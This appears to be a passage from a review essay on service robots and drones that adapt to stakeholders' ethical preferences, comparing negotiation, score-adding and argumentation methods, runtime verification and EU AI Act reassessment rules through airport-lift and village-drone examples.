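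Memon and colleagues intend the grades to show how important each disposition is to the user. They connect the sum with utilitarianism, which judges actions by how much good they do overall. They accept that their way of recording preferences may not suit other systems, and that the narrow range of grades may have reduced the number of agreements. In their view, these mathematical concerns don't affect whether the robots compute the correct result from the grades.

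That is true, but it doesn't help Alice if her grades shouldn't be added together. The app could ask her about a few combinations, such as the elderly traveller with a cat, and adjust the grades until the sums matched her answers.

Adding also rewards people who tick more boxes. If the app offered both "injured" and "walks with difficulty", one bad leg would count twice.

### False claims and private facts

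People can also tick boxes that don't apply to them. Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in a follow-up paper, *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*, in which a single robot argues for both users. In their example, the robot is guiding Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom, when Bob, who is elderly, interrupts to ask for the pharmacy. In Alice's profile, Bob's age scores 2 and her own two conditions score 7, so the robot rejects Bob's claim on her behalf. In Bob's profile, having a small child scores 5 and being elderly scores 4, so the robot accepts Alice's claim on his behalf and carries on to the bathroom. In simulations with ten invented users, all 90 results matched those the researchers worked out by hand.

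To guard against false claims, Reichert and colleagues require outside proof of some emergencies, such as a scanned boarding pass, and have the robot infer others from its sensors. They otherwise assume that users cooperate and leave deliberate deception to future work. A boarding pass can show that Bob is late, but it's much harder to prove that a crowded lift will make someone panic. Strict rules on proof would therefore be hardest on people with invisible conditions.

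Nobody can check whether a user's grades are sincere. Reichert and colleagues point out that the grades apply to everyone equally, so Alice can't rank her own emergency above Bob's. But she can favour the kind of need she has. If her leg will take months to heal, she could give injuries 5 and everything else 1. Her robot would then refuse to give way to Bob, and she would keep the lift if she had arrived first. She still couldn't make Bob's robot give way, because it uses Bob's grades. Inflated grades can therefore prevent an agreement but not force one, whereas reporting a false condition can win the lift outright.

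The negotiation also reduces users' privacy, although the two robots never exchange profiles and delete each other's offers afterwards. Users can withhold any condition, but they may lose the lift as a result. Disclosing one condition at a time is meant to reveal only what is necessary, but in the lift example it reveals more. Bob's robot discloses his age and his late flight, and Alice's discloses her injury. If Bob's robot had begun with the flight, Alice's would have computed 5 − 4 = 1 and accepted immediately, and the other two facts would have stayed private. Bob's robot chose the order using his grades, but whether Alice's robot accepts depends on her grades, which Bob's robot can't see.

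Memon and colleagues mention cryptographic methods that would let the robots compute a result without revealing the data behind it. Reichert and colleagues avoid the exchange between robots, but their single robot must hold both people's data temporarily. Neither approach makes it easy to explain the decision. If Alice asks why she has to wait, a full answer would reveal a stranger's age and travel plans, but "someone else needed the lift more" would leave her nothing to challenge.

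### Arguing instead of adding

*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that needs no grades. Each stakeholder writes norms in advance, because nobody can consult every stakeholder in real time. The software builds arguments from these norms and works out which defeat which. It accepts an argument only if it has rejected every argument that defeats that one. For example, if A defeats B, B defeats C and nothing defeats A, the software accepts A, rejects B and accepts C.

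It tries to resolve a dilemma in three steps:

1. It compares the arguments that each stakeholder's norms produce separately.
2. If that isn't enough, it pools the norms, so that one stakeholder's norm can supply a premise that another's needs.
3. If the dilemma remains, it uses rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in this context.

Their main example is a smart speaker that picks up signs of a serious danger to society. The user's norms require it to protect privacy and to report grave threats. The manufacturer's norms require it to collect data without the user's permission in such a case. A legal norm requires any company doing business in Norway to comply with the GDPR. The legal norms don't establish that the manufacturer does business there, but one of the manufacturer's norms does, because it counts registration in Norway as doing business there. When the software pools the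 norms, it can build an argument for GDPR compliance that neither the legal norms nor the manufacturer's norms support alone. That argument conflicts with the manufacturer's norm on collecting data without permission.

Liao and colleagues reject majority rule and any rule that lets the law, the manufacturer or the user win every time. They value arguments because people can inspect the norms and get reasons for a decision. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* adds that arguments may be easier to understand because they convey a sense of cause.

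Liao and colleagues acknowledge that stakeholders have to foresee which situations will be ethically sensitive, and that the software may find several equally justified answers. Rules of precedence, like first come, first served at the lift, are also a weak point. They decide the cases in which people disagree most, so it matters a great deal who writes them.

### The lift again

The choice of method can change who gets the lift. A simple alternative to negotiation is to add both users' scores for each outcome. Memon and colleagues don't give Bob's grades for Alice's conditions in the worked example, so suppose they total 4, as hers do. Bob would still get the lift, because letting him go first scores 7 on each profile, or 14 in total, while letting Alice go first scores 4 on each, or 8 in total.

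Suppose Alice inflates her grades, giving 5 to each of her own conditions and 1 to each of Bob's. Letting her go first scores 10 + 4 = 14, and letting Bob go first scores 2 + 7 = 9, so she gets the lift. In the negotiation, inflating her grades would only have prevented an agreement.

The Jiminy method requires someone to write norms. Suppose Alice's norm is that injured people go first unless someone else would miss a flight by waiting, and Bob's is that elderly people go first. The airport supplies a test for whether a passenger would miss a flight, and a rule that medical needs take precedence over age if nothing else decides the matter. If Bob would miss his flight, the exception in Alice's norm defeats her argument, and Bob goes first.

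But suppose Bob's gate is five minutes away and closes in 20 minutes, and the lift will be back in two minutes. He has time to wait, so the exception doesn't apply. The airport's rule then settles the conflict between injury and age, and Alice goes first. The negotiating robots would still choose Bob if his profile listed a boarding emergency, because they treat a condition as either true or false, and the length of the wait doesn't affect its score.

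| Situation | Negotiation | Adding both profiles | Argumentation with these norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | Bob | Bob | Bob |
| Alice inflates her grades | No agreement, so first come, first served | Alice | Bob |
| Bob has time to wait | Bob | Bob | Alice |

These cases were easy to construct and don't show how often the methods would differ in a real airport. A stricter definition of "emergency" would also fix the last case for the negotiating robots. Alice could also cheat the argumentation method by deleting the exception from her norm, but other people could read the norm and object.

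### From two people to a village

The drone has to deal with 30 households and an agency, while Memon and colleagues' robots negotiate only in pairs. Reichert and colleagues suggest running several two-person negotiations and combining the results, but do not specify how.

This could be difficult even with three people. Suppose Carol, who has a small child, joins Alice and Bob at the lift, and each of them has one condition. They grade the conditions like this:

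| | Elderly | Injured | Small child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice (injured) | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Bob (elderly) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Carol (small child) | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Agreements between pairs of stakeholders can leave the whole group deadlocked. If three robots are waiting for a lift, and Alice's gives way to Bob's, Bob's to Carol's, and Carol's to Alice's, then every pair has reached an agreement but no robot enters the lift.

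Majority votes can cycle in the same way when there are three or more options. A yes-or-no vote on one low flight avoids this, but it ignores how strongly people feel. If 29 households are mildly in favour, they will outvote the burgled resident every week. Adding up scores accounts for strength of feeling but rewards people who exaggerate it.

Trading concessions might work better. The robots' offers contain only reasons for going first, so Alice can't agree to wait now in return for priority later. Boltz and colleagues' hospital design includes a separate Mediator that looks for trade-offs between patients. In the drone case, a household might accept low flights in May if there were none in August. People could also negotiate a general rule instead of each decision, and Memon and colleagues cite 2021 work by Aydoğan and colleagues on such value-based negotiation of norms. Negotiating a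 rule would suit a village, where people have time to think and will have to live with one another afterwards.

Nallur and Collier (2019), in *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems*, want agents to develop ethical behaviour through their interactions. They argue that designers can't settle the ethics in advance when several actors share responsibility for a situation. An elder-care home, for example, might have robots with different jobs and moral rules dealing with the same residents.

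Robots that met at a lift every day might well develop a habit of letting late travellers through, but they might also develop one of letting the heaviest robot through. The fact that a convention emerged doesn't give the person who has to wait a reason to accept it.

### Can privacy and birds' nests share a scale?

The lift is a fairly easy case because Alice and Bob want the same thing, and the loser usually only has to wait. The grades also all measure how willing a user is to give way to a certain kind of person. The drone's planner, however, has to weigh filming gardens against disturbing nests, which are different kinds of harm.

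Autili and colleagues think that conflicts between human, societal and environmental concerns often involve incommensurable values, which have no common measure. They want systems to negotiate over these values without combining them into a single utility function, which would give each outcome one overall score. Three of the four authors also worked on RobEthiChor, which adds everything into one score, so their working software doesn't yet meet this goal.

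The case for a common scale is that the drone has to fly somewhere or stay on the ground, and any consistent policy for deciding implies a rate of exchange. If the drone will film two gardens to spare a nest but never three, a nest is worth between two and three gardens under its policy. Planners who refuse to state the rate have still chosen one, and they make it harder for residents to object.

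The case against is that people can choose between two things without having measured them. Philosophers often support this with the small-improvement argument. Suppose a village council is considering two routes:

- **The village route** films three gardens and disturbs no nests.
- **The reserve route** films no gardens and disturbs five nests.

The council thinks neither route is better. Suppose the operators change the village route so that they film only two gardens, and the council still thinks neither is better. If the original routes had been equal, this small improvement would have made the village route better. They can't have been equal, then, so a single score for each route can't reproduce the council's judgement.

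A defender of the common scale can reply that the council is only unsure of the rate. Let w be the number of disturbed nests that would be as bad as one filmed garden, and suppose the council is confident only that w is between 1 and 3. The village route films three gardens, so it is as bad as disturbing between 3 and 9 nests. The reserve route disturbs 5, so either route could be worse. If the village route filmed only two gardens, the range would be 2 to 6, and either route could still be worse.

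This reply also suggests what a system should do. Suppose a third route along the river films one garden and disturbs one nest, which is as bad as disturbing w + 1 nests, or between 2 and 4. For each w in the council's range, the river route is better than both the reserve route and the original village route. The drone can therefore take it without anyone settling the exact rate, or even agreeing that one exists.

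The dispute matters more when there is no river route. The council never endorsed setting w to 2, the midpoint, even though doing so would produce a clear answer. The system could instead look for limits that people do endorse, since Autili and colleagues note that a stakeholder may value something only up to a threshold. For instance, the agency might want data on the nests but need no more than one survey a month. If the conflict remains, the system should report that the options are undecided and let people choose.

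The village and the reserve could also take turns having flights overhead. This seems fair to households, which may be able to put up with an occasional flight. It could be worse for the birds, though, if a single disturbance can make some of them abandon their nests.

Argumentation doesn't remove the problem either. It can handle privacy and wildlife without putting numbers on them, but if the arguments tie, a rule of precedence still has to favour one side. Autili and colleagues want the system to be able to justify its trade-offs, and an honest justification here would include that someone had to choose between privacy and wildlife without a common measure.

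### Asking the people who lost

People are likely to approve of a method that has just let them go first, so the opinions of those who had to wait are more informative. Memon and colleagues tested their method only with invented users, as did Reichert and colleagues, though both teams want to study real ones. Autili and colleagues list how to evaluate fairness and acceptance among their open questions.

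Reichert and colleagues cite user studies which found that people accept a robot's interruption more readily when they hear that it benefits someone else. This is encouraging, but it makes methods for settling conflicts harder to compare, because the explanation may affect acceptance whichever method is used. Alice might accept even a coin toss if the robot added that the other passenger was unwell. To compare methods fairly, researchers would have to give people equally detailed, truthful explanations under each one.

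An airport with assistive robots could compare methods for settling conflicts by choosing one at random each day. The methods could be negotiation, added scores, argumentation, or a notice beside the lift reading "Passengers about to miss a flight go first. Otherwise, first come, first served." The robots would record the decision each method would have produced, so that researchers could focus on the encounters where the methods disagreed. The researchers would ask people who had waited whether they would accept the same method next time, without knowing whether they would have to wait again. They would also check a sample of the conditions people claimed, and count how often the same people had to wait, because considerate people might rate a method well even if they always lost under it.

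If people accepted the notice as readily as the negotiating robots, the airport should put up the notice, which requires no profiles and reveals much less about anyone's health. Negotiation would justify the profiles and the loss of privacy if people who lost under it were clearly more willing to use it again, and if few of the winners had lied. Even then, the result might not apply to the drone, because Alice can take the next lift, while a household under the flight path could lose every week.

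## Can changing ethical requirements be assured, and who may change them?

Suppose the village, the conservation agency and the aviation authority approve the drone in March, after engineers demonstrate its routes and the preferences it follows. By October, 11 households have changed their minimum distances, the operators have corrected six wrong guesses, and the drone flies a route that nobody discussed in March. Every change followed the agreed procedure, but nobody approved the resulting set of requirements.

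Ordinary self-adaptation is easier to check than a change in an ethical requirement because the standard stays the same. When Weyns's health service changes providers, anyone can test the new configuration against the same 10% limit on failed calls. Changing an ethical requirement changes the standard itself. If the software wrongly infers that the village no longer minds low flights, it will allow flights that harm the village, and its own tests will pass them because they rely on the same inference.

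Engineers can't avoid this by testing every set of preferences beforehand. If 30 households each choose among four minimum distances, there are 4³⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁸, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 36,000 years. Comparing each revision only with the previous one isn't enough either. If each revision is allowed to make the flights 5% more intrusive, 20 revisions could make them 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.7 times as intrusive.

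### Proving what must never change

It is more practical to prove that the hard limits hold whatever anyone prefers. Let θ be the recorded preferences, c the circumstances, π(θ, c) the flight plan that the software chooses, and H(c) the set of permissible plans, including staying on the ground. The engineers need to prove that:

π(θ, c) ∈ H(c) for every θ and every c

Assuring a limit can be easy even when stakeholders' preferences change. Suppose a drone must stay at least 50 metres above people. The planner works out a height h from everyone's preferences, and a final component sends the motors the larger of h and 50. The result is never below 50, so the engineers don't need to know anything about the residents or the planner. Most limits are harder to check because they depend on more than the system's own output. The battery reserve, for instance, depends on the wind.

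The proof also covers very little, since a drone could pass by obeying every aviation rule while ignoring every resident. But engineers could use the same approach for procedural requirements, such as the earlier meta-requirement that no inferred preference takes effect until the person confirms it. That requirement stays the same however often the preferences change, so the village could approve it in March and the engineers could prove in October that the software still follows it. This seems the best answer to the objection, although people who accept a procedure may still dislike its results.

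The hard limits can change too. Boltz and colleagues expect the component that checks these limits to adapt to new regulations, and a new aviation rule would require a new proof.

### Changing a check while it runs

Engineers can also use runtime verification, which compares a running system's behaviour with a formal requirement and reports violations but, unlike runtime enforcement, doesn't correct them. *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements* (Carwehl, Vogel and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for doing this when requirements change, and tests it on a network of body sensors.

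In their example, a central hub requests data from the sensors. The thermometer has to reply within two seconds, and the pulse sensor within two seconds after that, both before the current cycle ends. A person writes this requirement in a restricted form of English. The software translates it into a logic for statements about the order and timing of events, and builds an "observer", a small state machine that tracks progress. The observer moves from "closed" to "open" when a cycle starts, then waits for the thermometer, then for the pulse sensor. The observer enters an error state if a reply is late.

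Suppose the patient gets worse and needs a glucose sensor as well. The usual method is to delete the observer and start a new one, but the new observer begins in the closed state and waits for the next cycle, so nothing checks the current cycle. Carwehl and colleagues instead add a state for the glucose reply without resetting the observer. If the thermometer has already replied, the observer doesn't require another reply from it. The software puts the change in the same queue as the sensors' events, so it checks earlier events against the old requirement and later events against the new one.

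A person decides which requirements change and how. Carwehl and colleagues think that automating this would be difficult and possibly undesirable.

The method runs on a very cheap microcontroller with 8 kilobytes of memory. Processing an event took 0.13 milliseconds on average, and changing an observer took 1.01 milliseconds, compared with 5.11 for replacing it. In 180 tests covering nine requirements, the observers correctly identified every violation and every correct run, but the requirements did not change during those tests. The team also demonstrated five successive changes to one requirement, but could not measure accuracy because it had no independent set of correct answers for changing requirements.

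If the observer kept its current state, the care robot's rule for waking patients could change in the third minute without restarting the five-minute clock. But if the new rule shortened the limit to two minutes, the robot would immediately violate it, as Carwehl and colleagues acknowledge can happen. The robot should then alert the nurse at once, but nobody should blame it for missing the deadline, because the two-minute limit wasn't yet in force when the two minutes ran out.

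Carwehl and colleagues tested their method on technical requirements, not ethical ones. Some ethical requirements would also fit it, such as "after a resident withdraws permission, the camera stays off near the house". But an observer can't check whether a flight was too intrusive, because no event marks when it became so.

### Records and assurance cases

When residents ask why the drone flew past, somebody needs to be able to find out. Autili and colleagues want an explicit record of the preferences, constraints and circumstances behind each ethical adaptation. For one flight, it might contain:

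- **Preferences:** household 17 asked for 200 metres on 3 May and confirmed it by phone.
- **Constraints:** version 4 of the airspace rules, and a 20% battery reserve.
- **Circumstances:** nesting season, light wind, no village event.
- **Decision:** the river route, because it was the only one of three that satisfied every preference.

An auditor could feed the first three entries into the same version of the planner. If the planner produced a different route, the record would be incomplete or something else would have influenced the flight. If a preference turned out to be wrong, the operators could use the records to find every flight that relied on it and every neighbour's record based on the same guess.

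Records detailed enough for an audit also amount to surveillance. An auditor would want the operators to keep the resident's message that the grandchildren were staying until Sunday, rather than delete it on Monday. The operators could store only "temporary request, ended Sunday", which protects the family's privacy but prevents the auditor from checking that the request was genuine.

An assurance case brings such evidence together in a structured argument that a system does what its developers claim. Developers usually write it before deployment. Carwehl and colleagues describe an existing method, ENTRUST, that updates the assurance case after a self-adaptive system reconfigures itself. A case for the drone might look like this:

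| Claim | Evidence | When it needs renewing |
|---|---|---|
| The drone stays within the hard limits | A proof about the final component | When the limits or the component change |
| The flights follow the recorded preferences | Replayed flight records | After every flight |
| The records match what residents want | Residents' own confirmations | When someone changes their mind |
| The village accepts how the operators settle conflicts | A vote at the yearly meeting | At the next meeting |

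Software could automatically renew much of the evidence for the first two claims, but evidence for the other two has to come from people, and their confirmations are weaker evidence if the system has influenced what they want. An assurance case could therefore appear up to date while its evidence about residents was two years old. One remedy is to give confirmations an expiry date, after which the drone keeps further away until the household answers again.

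Autili and colleagues list records and assurance cases among their research questions and plan to develop them. None of these four methods seems to have a published test on ethical preferences that change during operation. SLEEC@run.time comes closest, but its 750 correct results came from rules that stayed fixed during each test.

### When a changed system needs a new assessment

European law already has rules on when a changed AI system needs reassessing. The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in some regulated products and systems for certain listed uses, such as triage of emergency patients. These duties would probably apply to the hospital robot that Boltz and colleagues describe, but probably not to the drone, because environmental monitoring isn't on the list.

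The duties don't apply yet, because a 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The delay happened partly because the technical standards for showing compliance were late.

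Before putting a high-risk system on the market, its provider has to show in a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains what happens when the system changes later. A change is a "substantial modification" if two conditions hold:

1. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment.
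2. It affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

The modified system then counts as new and needs another assessment. If a hospital makes the modification, it takes on the provider's duties. Since the comparison is with the original assessment, a long series of 5% changes should be detected even though each one is small.

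The European Commission's *Article 43* page makes an exception for systems that continue to learn: changes that the provider determined in advance and documented are not substantial modifications. The explanatory text on the Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the provider must also have assessed them. The Commission's online text doesn't yet include the Omnibus's amendments to Article 43, so the details may differ.

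None of this mentions ethical preferences. The closest example in CERRE's paper is a company that uses AI to rank job applicants. Its staff use the vendor's settings page to change the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off. The code and training data stay the same, but the risks may change. CERRE leaves open whether such changes are substantial and suggests what official guidance should cover. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines in June 2026.

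The table gives a plausible reading for changes to a triage robot that takes patients' preferences into account.

| Change | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| A patient picks an option that the provider assessed, such as letting elderly patients with similar needs go first | Ordinary use |
| The software learns how much weight to give a preference, within a range that the provider assessed and documented | Predetermined change, so no new assessment |
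| The hospital sets a weight outside that range | Unclear, but substantial if it affects compliance, for instance by making the results less accurate for some groups |
| Patients want a new kind of priority, such as for single parents, and the hospital adds it | Probably substantial if it affects compliance |
| The hospital starts using clinicians' profiles to judge their performance | Probably substantial, because the purpose has changed |

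The exception covers changes that a provider can describe beforehand, but Autili and colleagues want runtime reasoning because nobody can foresee all of people's ethical preferences. The more open-ended the system is, the less the exception will help. A provider could write "the system adapts to its users' values" in the documentation, but that description is too vague to assess. It would be better to specify the procedure for changing preferences and the range of permitted results. Regulators might accept that, but no guidance yet confirms it.

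Several permitted changes can also add up to one that nobody assessed. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses an AI system to estimate the risks of surgery, and a second system uses those estimates to decide when to raise an alarm after the operation. A planned update improves the first system but makes the second less reliable, even though the second is unchanged. The same could happen with preferences. If 29 households each move the drone a permitted distance away, every remaining route might pass over the thirtieth household.

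Article 43 lets providers assess their own systems for most of the listed uses, so a conformity assessment does not always involve an outsider. The people the system affects may have had no say in the original requirements either, which weakens the contrast between an approved system and one that changed later.

### Individuals, communities and society

Boltz and colleagues want systems to balance needs and ethics at the levels of individuals, communities and society. Their design has Connectors, a Mediator and an outside auditor. These parts suggest how decisions could be divided among the levels, though the design doesn't assign each decision to one. Individuals control their own Connectors, and the Mediator makes trade-offs between them. The auditor is a neutral body, perhaps authorised by the state. In the hospital example, it is an ethics committee.

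They compare the design to a democracy, in which citizens have rights, society balances competing interests, and watchdogs monitor the result. Clinicians get Connectors too, so a nurse could state preferences about overtime or about how the hospital uses productivity data. The triage system stores no models of people and must request what it needs from the Mediator. If negotiation fails, a fallback policy may limit or block what the system does.

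For the drone, this suggests that residents should control their own records, the village should control the procedure for settling conflicts, and lawmakers and regulators should control the hard limits. The operators could propose changes to the procedure and the hard limits but not approve them alone.

An individual's decision can also affect other people, though. Suppose the patient who is third in the triage queue generously swaps places with an elderly patient who is seventh. If the elderly patient's examination takes 40 minutes instead of 10, the patients in fourth, fifth and sixth place each wait half an hour longer. The Mediator would have to count their interests as well.

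Communities are harder still. Boltz and colleagues use "Human" to mean communities and society as well as individuals, and they require the Human to control the Connector. But a village of 30 households can't control a Connector until it has agreed on who speaks for it and what they should say. The village has to reach that agreement itself, because the architecture only provides a way to submit the result.

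The Mediator has the most power because it makes the trade-offs, and Boltz and colleagues leave open who would own and operate it. If the drone company did, each resident would still have a loyal representative, but the company would control how residents' preferences were traded off against its own. The auditor would help only if it could overrule the Mediator, not just report on it.

### Those who cannot negotiate

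Some of those a system affects, such as a walker, a six-year-old or a nesting bird, can't configure a Connector. Autili and colleagues ask how negotiation could include people affected only indirectly without making adaptation impractical, but they don't answer the question.

Even people who could take part may have no profile, so the software needs a default. Suppose the planner adds up how much each household minds having its garden filmed. One route passes two gardens whose owners rate this 3 out of 10, for a total of 6. Another passes six gardens whose owners have no profiles. If a missing profile counts as zero, the second route totals 0 and the drone takes it. The drone would keep flying over people who hadn't filled in the form, perhaps because they were ill, busy or unable to read it.

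Giving those households the village average of 3 would raise the second route's total to 18, so the drone would take the first. Giving them the maximum of 10 would protect them more, but it would send flights towards neighbours who had said they didn't mind much, and people would soon learn not to fill in the form. The average seems fairer, as long as the operators also try to reach the people who haven't answered.

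Even asking walkers for their preferences can be intrusive, since the drone would have to identify them to look up their answers. It makes more sense to protect everyone in the same way, for example by blurring every face before storing a picture. Hospital patients can avoid the triage robot by queueing for a nurse, but walkers have no equivalent way to opt out of the drone.

Parents usually speak for young children, but a 14-year-old may object to a camera that her parents welcome. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children who can form their own views the right to express those views on matters that affect them. The operators could let a child ask for more privacy than the parents chose, but not less, just as the drone could move away from a house without confirmation but would need confirmation to move closer.

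Birds need somebody to speak for them, and there are legal precedents for this. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, represented by two people, one nominated by Māori tribes and one by the government. An ecologist who gains nothing from the flights would be a better choice to represent the birds than the conservation agency, which wants the survey data.

Even a good representative shouldn't bargain as freely as the residents do. A household can accept low flights in May in return for a quiet August, but a quiet August doesn't help a bird that abandoned its nest in May. For those who can't negotiate, firm limits therefore seem safer than being represented in every negotiation. Their representatives could argue for the limits once a year, and the software would then apply them to each flight. This would also avoid slowing down adaptation, which is part of Autili and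 colleagues' concern.

### A preference that is lawful but demeaning

Some people's ethical preferences are unpleasant, and a system that follows them could put prejudice into practice. Donati and colleagues accept that their approach will empower people with opposing values, and call this neutrality "a burden that we have to accept". They compare it to valuing a free press whatever the newspapers print. They add that a system can record a preference without endorsing it or acting on it, and that built-in hard limits would block unlawful preferences.

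One of their own examples tests this reply well. A digital assistant holds an early slot at a public office and could offer to exchange it with a tattooed man in a wheelchair. Suppose its user is happy to swap with people in wheelchairs, but not if they have tattoos, because the user thinks tattooed people are scum.

The model can represent this easily. Donati and colleagues allow one extra fact about a situation to reverse a person's choice, so the software would record one disposition for wheelchair users without tattoos and the opposite for those with them. The hard limits would probably not help, because laws don't generally require people to give up their place in a queue, and few discrimination laws mention tattoos. The assistant would be working as designed when it looked for tattoos and withheld the offer.

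So hard limits screen out some prejudiced preferences, but not all of them. The limits may work better when an organisation carries out the preference. A patient who refuses care from nurses of a particular ethnic group may not be breaking the law, but a hospital that arranged its shifts to comply might be. Designers should check whether the organisation may lawfully act on a preference, not only whether the person may lawfully hold it.

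The comparison with the press doesn't justify what the assistant does either, because a newspaper that prints an insult leaves its readers to decide how to respond, while the assistant acts on the insult and makes the man wait longer. If thousands of people used assistants set to the same preference, he would wait longer all over the city and never meet anyone he could argue with.

A stricter filter could exclude all preferences about what other people should get, which the philosopher Ronald Dworkin called "external" preferences, as opposed to "personal" preferences about what one gets oneself. This would exclude the preference about tattoos, but also "give precedence to elderly people" and everything else in Alice's profile at the airport lift, because kindness to strangers is an external preference too. To separate kindness from contempt, designers have to look at the content of a preference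 as well as its form, which means giving up some neutrality.

They could do this by restricting profiles to a list of permitted facts about other people. The list might include need, age and urgency, but it would leave out tattoos. The village or the hospital's patients could debate the list and add to it, and anyone proposing an addition would have to explain it to the people it described. The list would exclude some harmless preferences, and a prejudiced majority could still write a bad one.

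It would barely restrict the user's freedom, since a right to make petty choices doesn't include a right to have software carry them out. The assistant would offer the swap to anyone in a wheelchair or to nobody, whichever the user preferred. A user who still wanted to refuse the man because of his tattoos could turn the assistant off and refuse him in person.
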